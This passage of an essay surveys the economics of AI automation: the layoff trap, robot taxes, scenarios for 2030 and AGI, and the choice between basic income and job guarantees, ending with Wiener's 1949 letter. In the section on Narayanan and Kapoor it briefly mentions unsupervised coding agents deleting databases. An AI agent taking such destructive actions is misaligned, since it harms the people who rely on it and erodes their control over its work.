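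With logarithmic utility, a developer who makes $50,000 in the year after losing her job and expects to earn $110,000 three years later would value a dollar now 2.2 times as much as a dollar then. She would therefore give up $2,000 in three years for $1,000 today. Other people, who can save at 5%, would accept $1,158 in three years for the same $1,000. Both sides would gain from a loan, but nobody offers one. Slower automation does something similar, because it keeps her wages up when she most needs the money and leaves everyone else with somewhat less output. Firms ignore this effect because each one takes wages as given.

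In the simple version of the model, a tax on automation combined with labour-market programmes makes displaced workers better off and nobody worse off. Beraja and Zorzi then build a more realistic version that matches how pay in American occupations has changed since 1980. Without a tax, half of the automation happens within 16 years. The best policy stretches this to 22 years, with a tax that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

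Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, so the realistic version is no longer a Pareto improvement. The overall gain is 0.20%. To help displaced workers as much through wage supplements, the government would have to give the average displaced worker about $20,000.

Many software engineers have savings, so they would benefit less than the workers in this model. Recent graduates with student loans are probably the most similar to those workers. But coding agents spread among developers in a year or two rather than sixteen, which leaves people less time to adjust.

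In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) also recommend temporary taxes to soften the effects of Chinese imports and of technologies that replace routine jobs. They apply the same method to Colombia's 1990 trade liberalisation and conclude that the government should have opened the market more gradually.

### The AI layoff trap

In each of these arguments, a firm could automate too much even without competitors. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents an argument that requires competition. Workers are also customers, so a firm that lays people off reduces spending on its own products and its rivals'. The firm keeps all the savings from the layoffs but bears only a fraction of the lost sales.

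Their model has N identical firms in one sector. Each has a fixed number of tasks, which a person does at wage w or AI does at cost c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Installing AI gets harder with each further task, and k measures how fast that cost rises. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's products. A displaced worker recovers a share η of her former pay from a new job or from benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by this amount:

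l = λ(1 − η)w

The sales loss is spread evenly, so a firm that automates a task loses only l/N itself. It keeps automating until the next task would cost more to install than it saves, which gives the share of tasks it automates:

each firm alone: (s − l/N)/k

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss:

all firms together: (s − l)/k

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3. Automating a task then saves 0.7 and reduces sales by 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35. With k = 1 and ten firms, each firm automates 0.7 − 0.035 = 66.5% of its tasks, although all ten would earn more if they stopped at 35%. The table shows one firm's gain or loss per $100 of its original payroll, compared with a sector in which no firm automates.

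| | The other nine automate 35% | The other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +$6.10 | −$3.80 |
| This firm automates 66.5% | +$11.10 | +$1.20 |

A firm earns more by automating 66.5%, whatever the others do. All ten therefore do so, and each ends up with $1.20 instead of $6.10. The firms can foresee this result and still have no reason to automate less. Workers' total income falls by 47% instead of 25%.

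More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would automate 35%, because it bears the whole loss of sales. With an unlimited number of firms, each would automate 70%, and the owners would gain nothing from the technology.

### Why they recommend a tax

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas check whether several remedies change a firm's gain from automating one more task. A universal basic income doesn't, because it adds the same amount to sales however much the firm automates. A tax on profits doesn't either, since a firm that keeps 70% of its profit still wants the largest possible profit.

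Giving workers a share of profits reduces automation, because they spend part of it in the sector. But in the ten-firm example, even giving workers all the profits would reduce automation only from 66.5% to 63.6%, and no firm would share profits voluntarily. If nine of the ten firms agreed to act together, they would automate 38.5%. But each could earn more by breaking the agreement, and the others couldn't easily check whether it had.

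A tax on each automated task works because it charges the firm for the sales its rivals lose:

tax = l × (1 − 1/N) = 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315

Each firm then automates 0.7 − 0.035 − 0.315 = 35%. The government could spend the tax revenue on retraining, which would raise η and reduce the tax needed later. If only one country imposed the tax, automated work might move abroad, so the paper suggests border charges like those proposed for carbon.

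By their formula, the gap would also close without a tax if displaced workers recovered all their lost pay. They expect retraining and wage insurance to only narrow the gap, because workers in past waves of displacement consistently recovered less than their full pay.

### Testing the trap's assumptions

The 31.5-point gap in the example depends heavily on the numbers chosen. The table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed.

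| Assumption | Each firm automates | Best for all owners |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 66.5% | 35% |
| Displaced workers recover 80% of their pay | 69% | 60% |
| Workers spend 2% of their income in the sector | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| Owners spend half their profits in the sector | 63.6% | 35% |

In the original example, displaced workers recover only 30% of their pay. American men who lost jobs in mass layoffs recovered much more, so 80% is closer to the evidence. Software developers also spend very little of their income on the kind of software they make. A sector that gets half of all workers' spending would have to cover much of the economy.

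If the sector is that large, the money firms save must also come back as spending. In the basic model, owners spend nothing in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption in an extension and find that the gap narrows but remains, as in the last row of the table. Even there, nobody who receives the money paid for AI and its installation spends any of it in the sector. If AI suppliers, installers and owners all spent half their income there, as workers do, sales would not fall at all, because every dollar a firm receives is eventually someone's income. Rich people do spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, but the model leaves out the central bank, which can respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates, and the government, which can spend more or cut taxes.

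It also omits the gain to customers. Each firm produces a fixed amount, so when spending falls, the price falls and buyers get the same products for less. Buyers gain what the firms lose in sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count only wages and profits as welfare, and concede in an extension with more productive AI that this understates the gains in real consumption. Adding the buyers' gain to the original example changes the accounts as follows, per $100 of original payroll.

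| | Firms automate 35% | Firms automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | +$6.10 | +$1.20 |
| Buyers, through lower prices | +$12.30 | +$23.30 |
| Workers | −$24.50 | −$46.60 |
| Total | −$6.10 | −$22.10 |

The total is still negative after the lost sales cancel out, for the same reason as with the ten specialists. Society pays 30 cents for AI to free a worker who then earns 30 cents elsewhere, so it gains nothing and still has to pay for installation. With these numbers, the best amount of automation is none. If displaced workers recovered 80% of their pay, society would gain $10.70 at the 69% automation that firms would choose, compared with a maximum of $12.50 at 50%. Firms would still automate too much, but society would get most of the possible gain.

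The trap is therefore a real danger if displaced workers stay out of work, mainly because of their idle time rather than the sales that firms take from each other. Policies that get people back to work reduce that idle time directly, while the recommended tax would raise the cost of AI from 0.30 to 0.615 per task.

Fixed output also removes the main way automation creates jobs. A firm in the model can't use its lower costs to cut prices and win customers from other sectors, so the elasticity rule doesn't apply. In an extension where AI produces more per task than a person, the gap widens because each firm tries to take market share from the others and none succeeds. The gap also remains when wages can fall or new firms can enter.

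Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that falling profits alongside spreading mass layoffs would be the sign of a trap, and that displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale. American corporate profits reached a record share of national income in the third quarter of 2026.

### Two stable outcomes

In the layoff trap, automating is always a firm's best choice. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes local markets, such as those for law practices, design studios and accounting offices that already use AI, in which the best choice depends on what other firms do. Each firm can keep its team of specialists alongside the AI or let AI take over much of the team's work. A team lets the firm charge more and keep more of each dollar of sales, but the payroll is the same in busy and quiet years. AI costs less in quiet years because the firm pays for use.

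Suppose each firm has a team that costs $1 million a year, and AI could replace half of it. The firm spends 10% of its sales revenue on AI with the full team and 35% with half the team. Keeping everyone therefore adds $500,000 in wages but saves 25 cents per dollar of sales, so it pays off if sales exceed $2 million. Clients outside the region buy $1.6 million of services from each firm, and local specialists spend half their wages on local firms' services. Each firm then sells $2.1 million if all firms keep their teams, which is above the threshold, and $1.85 million if all automate, which is below it.

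| One firm's yearly profit | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its team | $890,000 | $665,000 |
| It automates | $865,000 | $702,500 |

Both outcomes are stable, because no firm gains by being the only one to change, but every firm earns $187,500 more when all keep their teams. Banerjee and Wang prove that keeping teams is more profitable for every firm whenever both outcomes are possible. They call the less profitable outcome a big push in reverse, after an older theory in which factories succeed only if many open at once, because each one's workers buy the others' goods.

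When firms reorganise at different times, those facing the same starting conditions rebuild their teams if they expect the local market to grow and automate if they expect it to shrink. An improvement in AI can also push a region into automation even when the better outcome is still possible.

To get automated firms to rebuild their teams, Banerjee and Wang propose a transfer between firms instead of a permanent tax. If 40% of the firms in the example still had full teams, each automated firm would pay $75,000 a year and each firm with a full team would receive $112,500. The payments balance, so the government spends nothing. Keeping or rebuilding a team becomes worth $187,500 more a year, which is enough to make automated firms rebuild at their next opportunity if hiring and training are cheap. The payments stop once every firm has a team. Carmakers already make similar payments under Chinese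 rules that set a quota for electric cars, and they bought 10.9 billion yuan of credits from each other in 2021.

If rebuilding is expensive, the best policy may be to keep the remaining teams, or to let automation continue where few are left. If more than one path is possible, firms also need to believe that others will rebuild.

With the numbers above, the trap exists only if AI can replace between about 47% and 52% of a team. Both outcomes are possible in that range, while below it every firm keeps its team and above it every firm automates. The range would be narrower if residents spent less than half their income on local services, or if displaced workers quickly found other work and spent their pay locally. It disappears if AI alone becomes as profitable per dollar of sales as a team with AI. Local ownership of the firms doesn't solve the problem, since payments for AI leave the region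 either way.

Banerjee and Wang measure the welfare of the region's workers and firm owners and leave out the AI supplier, which is outside the region. Money that leaves Cleveland for San Francisco is a loss to Cleveland, but San Francisco's shops and restaurants get some of it. Their argument is therefore stronger for a town than for a country. It also applies poorly to software companies, most of which sell far beyond the places where their staff live.

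### Reasons for too little automation

Other distortions lead firms to automate too little. An AI supplier with market power charges more than its product costs to supply, so some firms keep doing by hand what a machine could do more cheaply. Suppose the supplier of the ten specialists' program could provide it for $30,000 a year but charged every customer $900,000, because larger firms would pay that. The firm would keep its specialists, and society would lose the $570,000 a year it would have gained if they had moved to other work.

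A firm protected from competition also has less reason to look for savings. John Hicks remarked in 1935 that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. In some professions, the law requires a licensed person to do or approve work that software could do, such as signing off building plans. Some of these rules prevent dangerous mistakes, but they also protect licence holders' incomes.

Firms may also adopt new tools too slowly because they bear the cost of their own mistakes while others learn from them. The first company to work out how to organise developers around coding agents may spend a year on failed attempts, and rivals can then get what it learned by hiring its staff. Similarly, if innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, as Nordhaus estimated, they have too little incentive to invent useful programs.

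The layoff-trap model can also produce too little automation. If displaced workers moved to jobs that paid 20% more than their old ones, each layoff would raise the sector's sales. With ten firms, each would get only a tenth of the increase from its own layoffs, so they would automate 71% of tasks when 80% would be best for them all. The right policy would then be to subsidize automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider such pay gains unlikely, given how much displaced workers have lost in the past.

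Firms can automate too much in some places and too little in others at the same time. A bank may replace a well-paid support team with a chatbot that saves little, while a hospital keeps a scheduling system that wastes hours of its nurses' time. A general tax on automation would discourage both the chatbot and a better system for the hospital.

### How large should a robot tax be?

Economists have long had a general argument against taxing machines. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that a government should not tax goods that firms use to make other goods, even if it needs to redistribute income, provided it has enough other taxes. It should instead let firms produce as much as possible, then redistribute the proceeds.

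Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, explain why this may fail for automation. The government wants to help routine workers, whom robots replace, but it can see how much people earn and not whether their work is routine. If it gives people on low incomes too much help, skilled workers can cut their hours and claim the same help. A tax on robots raises routine workers' pay relative to skilled workers' pay, which makes redistribution easier.

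In the December 2020 version, they calculate an optimal robot tax of 5.1% for the decade from 2018, 2.2% for the next decade, 0.6% for the one after that, and zero from then on. The tax helps older routine workers who can no longer change occupation. Once those workers retire, it would only weaken young people's incentive to learn other skills. A government would be tempted to keep the tax for each new group of routine workers, so it has to commit in advance to ending it. In their model, automation raises total tax revenue, so their argument differs from that of Bill Gates, who proposed taxing robots to replace the tax that displaced workers used to pay.

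The case for reducing the tax to zero assumes that young people can tell which skills will last. Many people who chose computing degrees thought they were making the safe choice. If nobody can tell which occupations AI will automate next, new groups of stranded workers will keep appearing, and the case for ending the tax is weaker.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) show, without detailed assumptions about technology, that the best tax on robots depends mainly on how much robots change wages at different levels of income, which economists can measure. Using Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for American industrial robots, they got a tax of 3.78% to 6.42%, but by publication the range was 1% to 3.7%, as Dizikes (2022) reports in *Should we tax robots?*. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".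 The income tax can do most of the redistribution more efficiently, which leaves little need for a robot tax. The best robot tax may even fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then affects inequality less.

| Source | Reason for the tax | Best rate | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow | 5% to 7% | About zero by year 25 |
| Rebelo and colleagues | Older routine workers can't change occupation | 5.1% | Zero after three decades |
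| Costinot and Werning | Robots widen pay gaps | 3.78% to 6.42% | May fall as robots spread |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Layoffs reduce rivals' sales | 105% of AI's cost, in the ten-firm example | Falls as displaced workers recover more pay |

The last rate is much higher because, in the ten-firm example, displaced workers recover only 30% of their pay and owners spend nothing in the sector. If workers recovered 80%, the rate would be 30%.

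A 5% tax would raise the price of the program that replaces the ten specialists from $100,000 to $105,000, and the firm would still dismiss all ten. The tax would raise $500 a year for each specialist, who loses $20,000. Small taxes mostly prevent automation that saves almost nothing, which is also the kind most likely to be wasteful.

A tax on AI would be harder to design than one on industrial robots. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect tax authorities to measure automation from payroll and purchasing records. But a company pays the same subscription for a coding agent whether it then builds more software or dismisses a third of its developers. To tax only the companies that dismiss developers, officials would have to estimate how many developers each would have employed without the agent.

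## Would the answer change if AI did the whole job?

Most of the reasons to expect software jobs to survive depend on people still doing part of the work. If AI did the whole job, it would undermine the arguments from elastic demand, new tasks for people, and the rising value of senior engineers' judgement.

### The last tenth of the work

Suppose people do all the work on a product, and AI then takes over a share x of it at a twentieth of what people cost. If the old cost is 1, the new cost is (1 − x) + 0.05x, or 1 − 0.95x. When the price equals the cost and the elasticity of demand is ε, the amount of human work compared with the start is:

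(1 − x) × (1 − 0.95x)^(−ε)

The first part is the share of each unit that people still make, and the second is the growth in sales.

| Share of work AI does | Price | Human work, elasticity 1.5 | Human work, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −48% | +31% | −31% |
| 80% | −76% | +70% | −59% |
| 90% | −86% | +81% | −74% |
| 95% | −90% | +64% | −84% |
| 99% | −94% | −31% | −96% |
| 100% | −95% | −100% | −100% |

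With elastic demand, employment nearly doubles while AI takes over the first nine-tenths of the work, then falls to zero over the last tenth. The price can't fall below what the AI costs, so sales stop growing while the human share of the work keeps shrinking. Higher elasticity delays the fall in employment but can't prevent it.

When this trade is 90% automated, it has 81% more work for people than before, so an economist looking at it then might conclude that automation was good for workers. The elasticity would also probably fall with the price, as it did for cloth, so employment would peak sooner than the table suggests.

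### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a June 2026 essay that AI will not take over the last part of software engineering. They divide the job into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a product that somebody has checked and will take responsibility for. They say all three parts require a deep understanding of the code and the business, and that AI has shortened only the second.

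They cite a 2019 paper that found developers spent 9% to 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. On those figures, making coding instant would raise a developer's output by 10% to 156%. They conclude that AI has already brought most of this gain, and that perfect execution would change little.

Deciding is hard to automate, they say, because it means weighing users' needs, the market, the company's priorities and sometimes regulation. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every company can use it to decide equally well, so a company's advantage then comes from higher-level decisions that people still make. Delivering is hard to automate because customers need someone to be accountable. Even if AI became reliable enough to go unchecked, society could keep people accountable through liability law, regulation and shared norms. Engineers would then be like crane operators, who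 control a machine that does the heavy lifting.

Coding agents now often review code, work in teams and finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This weakens the claim that AI speeds up only the middle of the job, because Narayanan and Kapoor count testing, verification and maintenance as part of delivery. If agents took over enough of that work to cover 80% of a developer's week, the developer could produce at most five times as much as before.

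People still have to step in often, for example in most of Google DeepMind's code changes. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite SWE-chat, a dataset of developers' sessions with coding agents, in which only 44% of the agents' code survived into commits. The developers volunteered to share their sessions, so they may not be typical. All of this evidence concerns what AI can do now, so it doesn't support the stronger claim that the outer layers would be hard to automate even with a much more capable AI.

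The argument about deciding also depends partly on AI's limits, because AI may learn to weigh users' needs. The point about competitive advantage doesn't depend on those limits, but it protects few jobs. A company may have 200 engineers who each make small technical decisions and five people who choose its products. If the valuable decisions move up to the five, people still decide, but the company needs far fewer of them.

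The accountability argument has the same weakness. A crane needs an operator, but it replaces the gang that used to carry the loads. If one engineer can answer for the work of twenty agents that check each other, the law can require a human in charge without keeping many engineers employed. Firms may also cut back on checking to save money. Narayanan and Kapoor regard stories of unsupervised agents deleting databases as rare exceptions, though they call the lack of data on unsupervised use one of the most critical gaps.

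So their case for future jobs relies heavily on growing demand for software. People can eat only so much food, they argue, but the amount of software has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. A developer who commented on the essay added that expectations rise too. His colleagues complained that their company's product search had got worse, though it hadn't changed, because they had become used to smarter search elsewhere.

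They also doubt that lawyers or doctors will build their own software with AI. People had similar hopes for the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and still needed programmers. The comparison is weaker for agents, which take instructions in ordinary language and ask about what is unclear, but someone without training still can't easily tell whether the result is safe to use.

AI can also eliminate a job without doing the work. Chegg, which sells homework help, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, have both laid off staff because people now ask AI instead. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish these layoffs from AI replacing engineers and compare them to the disappearance of telegraph operators, though the distinction matters little to the engineers who lose their jobs.

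### Forecasts from the AI companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. In The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), US congressman Greg Casar says Amodei predicted Great Depression levels of unemployment. That somewhat overstates the prediction, since American unemployment reached 24.9% in 1933.

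The case for such forecasts is that AI can do a wider range of work than earlier machines. A power loom could weave but not keep accounts, so a displaced weaver could look for office work. Someone who loses an office job to AI may find that AI can also do the next job she applies for, as well as any new tasks it creates. Entry-level jobs would go first because they consist mostly of well-defined tasks that a senior colleague already checks. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) considers a future in which AI is a general substitute for human labour and many people struggle to cope with the effects.

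In May, according to Fortune (2026), Amodei described how the 10% of a job that AI leaves can expand to fill people's time and make them ten times as productive. In June, he argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The two statements are compatible, because when demand is elastic, employment can boom at 90% automation and collapse at 100%.

So far, the job market doesn't match Amodei's forecast. Fortune reported in July that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, had reviewed 18 months of the company's research and found no significant effect of AI on the US labour market as a whole. Unemployment was 4.2% in June. AI companies benefit from such forecasts, which make their products seem very powerful to investors and customers, but warnings of mass unemployment also invite regulation.

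Other forecasts are much milder. *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's employment agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs there over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear. The new jobs may still require skills that displaced workers lack.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Anthropic published three scenarios for the American economy. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that turns assumptions about AI into results for output, pay and jobs. The model counts the 62% of workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs as knowledge workers, and only their work is directly exposed to AI. The upper part of the table gives the assumptions and the lower part the results.

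| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | +35% | +57% | +123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per four automated | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Output, compared with no AI** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
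| **Knowledge workers' pay, compared with no AI** | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| **Other workers' pay, compared with no AI** | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| **Knowledge jobs since mid-2026** | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| **Unemployment, all workers** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| **Labour share (60% without AI)** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, people use AI for 60% of half the economy's tasks. That is 30% of all tasks, or about half of today's knowledge work. Unemployment among knowledge workers reaches 17.9%, even though AI is far from doing everything.

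Korinek and colleagues say their scenarios are not predictions and assign them no probabilities. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI, and the median respondent's answers imply results close to the substantial scenario. The scenarios differ little through 2027, so a calm job market in 2026 is compatible with any of them.

The model assumes an elasticity of 0.5 for how readily buyers switch between tasks as relative prices change, which conflicts directly with Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism. At that value, when AI makes some knowledge work cheaper, total spending on it falls, so knowledge jobs shrink even if AI only assists people. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that some reviewers questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all. Demand for software could still be elastic while demand for knowledge work as a whole is not, because buyers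 can shift spending to software from other kinds of knowledge work.

The results also depend on how fast pay adjusts. If knowledge workers' pay fell freely in the extreme scenario, it would end up 42% lower than without AI, but their unemployment would be only 2.6%. If their pay hardly adjusted, it would be slightly higher than without AI, but their unemployment would reach 24%. The average wage in the extreme scenario rises 10%, but it falls 9% if the supply of capital is hard to expand.

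The model leaves out several things that would make the results worse for workers. It assumes that displaced workers who find jobs in the other group immediately earn that group's full wage, although workers displaced in mass layoffs have had large and lasting earnings losses. It also omits the jobs lost when people spend less, and any rapid progress in robotics, which would threaten the physical jobs that displaced knowledge workers move into. On the other hand, the results could be too pessimistic because the model omits government policy, and several reviewers thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

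### Wages when machines can do every task

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform every task people can. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity and assume that technology automates increasingly complex ones. In their model, wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to the accumulation of capital, meaning the machines and computers that do the automated work.

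A small model of this kind shows the race. Suppose a person and a machine are equally good at any task a machine can do, and that tasks complement each other, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. If α is the share of tasks that machines do and K is the number of machines per worker, then:

output per worker = 1 / [α²/K + (1 − α)²]

wage = (output per worker)² × (1 − α)²

When machines can do everything, a worker adds as much output as one more machine, so with K machines per worker, output per worker is K + 1 and the wage is 1.

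| Tasks automated | Machines per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| Three-quarters | 4 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Three-quarters | 16 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 64% |
| All | 16 | 17 | 1 | 6% |
| All | 160 | 161 | 1 | 0.6% |

From the first row to the second, automation outpaces investment. Output rises by half, but wages fall by two-fifths because the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks. In the third row, investment has caught up, and wages are higher than ever because human work is scarce compared with what machines produce. In the last two rows, human work is no longer scarce, so wages stay at 1 however many machines the economy builds.

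Korinek and Suh find that wages may rise forever if automation proceeds slowly enough. Wages collapse if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can get and machines reach it, and they can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. Resources in fixed supply, such as land, can make the decline worse. But if AI also speeds up productivity growth, workers and owners may both gain.

Total income and the value of human labour can therefore move in opposite directions. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that full automation of production would greatly raise growth and lower labour's share of income, while wages could rise or fall. If output grows tenfold, total pay is unchanged if labour's share drops from 50% to 5%, but falls by 80% if the share drops to 1%.

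In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which isn't essential to growth. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of the supplementary work. AI could do that work too, but the computers have more valuable uses. Fortune quotes him as writing that much of today's work "may never be automated" for this reason.

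Even if AI left these jobs to people, they would not necessarily be well paid. In Restrepo's model, a wage approaches the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. If AI could do a developer's job with $5,000 worth of computing a year, no employer would pay a person more than that to do it. This limit would fall if better AI needed less computing for the job, and rise if demand for computing were strong. Labour's share of income also approaches zero in the model, so output would hardly fall if people stopped working.

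### Where the gain would come from

If the ten specialists never found other work, the program that replaced them would cost society $100,000 a year, and any gain would have to come from extra output.

Suppose the firm runs nine more copies of the program for another $900,000 a year, and buyers value the extra work at $2 million. Society gains $1.1 million on the nine copies and loses $100,000 on the first, so it is $1 million a year better off even though ten people are permanently out of work. The firm and its customers gain $1.8 million, and the specialists lose $800,000. The change easily passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, but the specialists now have no wages, so a transfer matters much more to them than when they lost a quarter of their pay.

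Anthropic's extreme scenario follows the same pattern nationally. Capital income is 81% higher than it would be without AI, while total pay is almost unchanged. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore knowledge workers' income and still leave everyone else over 20% better off on average. They point out that no society has made a transfer of that size in response to technological change.

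But compensating knowledge workers would take 84% of the increase in GDP if AI spread as in the substantial scenario but automated 90% of the work it touched and created no new tasks, and if capital were hard to expand.

People could also receive the gains as owners. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2026 that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough and that citizens should hold a stake in AI-driven wealth (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). Paying $12,000 a year to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion annually. A public fund earning 5% a year would need about $65 trillion to cover this, around twice the country's annual output. The payments would also fall if AI companies' profits fell. Amodei has suggested financing long-term income support with taxes on the companies involved or on capital gains.

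### Full employment or cash payments

Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, wants the government to aim for jobs rather than equal payments to everyone. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) accepts that the country would need to tax and share very concentrated gains from AI. But he objects that equal payments don't account for the purpose and social connection people get from work, and that their cost would crowd out spending on new jobs.

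He also argues that full employment gives workers bargaining power, because people with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions. A basic income would also strengthen workers' position by making it easier to refuse a bad job, but it wouldn't provide another job offer. Sperling would spend AI revenue on jobs in care, education and public service. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that he calls these "double dignity jobs" because they pay decently and help others live with dignity.

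Sperling's main precedent is the New Deal of the 1930s. Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him that sending cheques to the unemployed could cost much less than employing them on public works, but he chose public works anyway. Sperling cites evidence that men who took part in the Civilian Conservation Corps, a New Deal programme, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. To show that the work itself made the difference, researchers would have to compare them with men who got the same money without working.

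Supporters of a basic income start from a different principle. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, written for the Basic Income Earth Network, Mureithi (2026) argues that economic security should not depend entirely on finding a job in an increasingly automated economy. Mureithi also cites the futurist Martin Ford's point that if jobs no longer give consumers purchasing power, something else has to.

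The usual objection to a guaranteed income is that people would work less. Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, reports evidence against this from a trial in Stockton, California, and from Alaska's yearly payments to residents from oil money. Those payments are too small to live on, so they are weak evidence about a full basic income. But the objection matters less as AI does more of the work. If a company doesn't need an engineer, nobody loses anything when she stays at home. Mureithi accepts that the cost of a basic income is a major obstacle.

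Sperling's plan does well on cost in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where unemployment is about eight percentage points above normal, or some 14 million people. Paying each of them $60,000 would cost about $840 billion a year, around 2% of GDP, plus supervisors and equipment. A basic income of $12,000 would cost about 7% of GDP. But a software developer earning the average $148,100 would still lose almost 60% of her pay in a public job at $60,000, and she would have far less on the basic income if she found no work.

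A negative income tax costs less than a universal payment because the amount paid falls as earnings rise. For example, a person with no income might get $15,000 and lose 50 cents for each dollar earned, so the payment reaches zero at $30,000 in earnings. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* assessed 24 policies for a range of futures and recommends a negative income tax as the main policy in a phased strategy, supported by targeted industrial policy. Teams of AI agents evaluated the policies, so the ranking is closer to a structured opinion than to a measurement.

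The remaining disagreement is about whether work matters apart from pay. Sperling points out that the long-term unemployed have worse health, more divorces and higher death rates. But they have also lost their income, usually while most people around them still work, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from not having a job. Betsey Stevenson, an economist quoted by the Ford School at the University of Michigan, says that most Americans don't get meaning from their jobs and that purpose comes from connections within a community. Her evidence includes the finding that people in richer countries report less purpose, but that is a weak guide to how losing a career affects someone.

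Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that societies already know how to support people without jobs. According to an introduction to the essay, most Americans don't have a job at any given time, because they are children, retired or caring for someone. Few people think less of them for it, perhaps because others believe they have done their share or will do it later. This is close to Sperling's idea of contribution.

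Creating jobs is easiest to defend while there is useful work that machines can't do. If AI and robots could do all useful work, a public job would be a cash payment conditional on attendance, except where people want a human to do the work even if a machine could do it as well, as many might in counselling or care for the dying.

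## How do software professionals judge their own part in automating work?

Much of the software that developers build does tasks that other people used to do, such as checking invoices or booking appointments, and coding agents now do some of the developers' own tasks. Until recently, the effect on other people's jobs got more attention. In *Optimizing APIs*, a 2023 student thesis at the University of Virginia, Nguyen argued that automation helps software engineers work faster but replaces factory workers, who get little chance to learn new skills. He wrote it just after an internship in which automated tools tested and deployed his code, and two years before autonomous coding agents reached GitHub.

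### Wiener's letter and Weizenbaum's criticism

In August 1949, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the United Automobile Workers. A large company had asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control equipment. He would have advised it to build a small, cheap, fast computer that could read instruments such as thermometers and drive machinery. But he expected this to lead to car assembly lines without employees, and he thought the resulting unemployment could only be disastrous under the industrial system of the time, so he turned the company down.

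In the letter, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), Wiener conceded that his refusal would not change much, because somebody else would soon give companies the same advice. He therefore offered his ideas to the union for free, and said he would support it whether it helped to make the machines and secured the profits for workers or tried to suppress the technology. If Reuther wasn't interested, Wiener would look for a company with a decent labour policy, though he knew of none that was both honest enough and strong enough to keep control of the idea. He had already written in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), an extract from his best-known book, that people in his field were in an uncomfortable moral position because they could not suppress what they had started.

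According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, Wiener's approaches to unions never led to the joint planning he wanted, and over a million American factory workers lost jobs to automation in a first wave that began in the 1960s, including 160,000 members of Reuther's car workers' union. Wiener had guessed that a critical situation would arise within ten to twenty years. He was right about the car workers but not about the country as a whole, where unemployment was about 3.5% in 1969.

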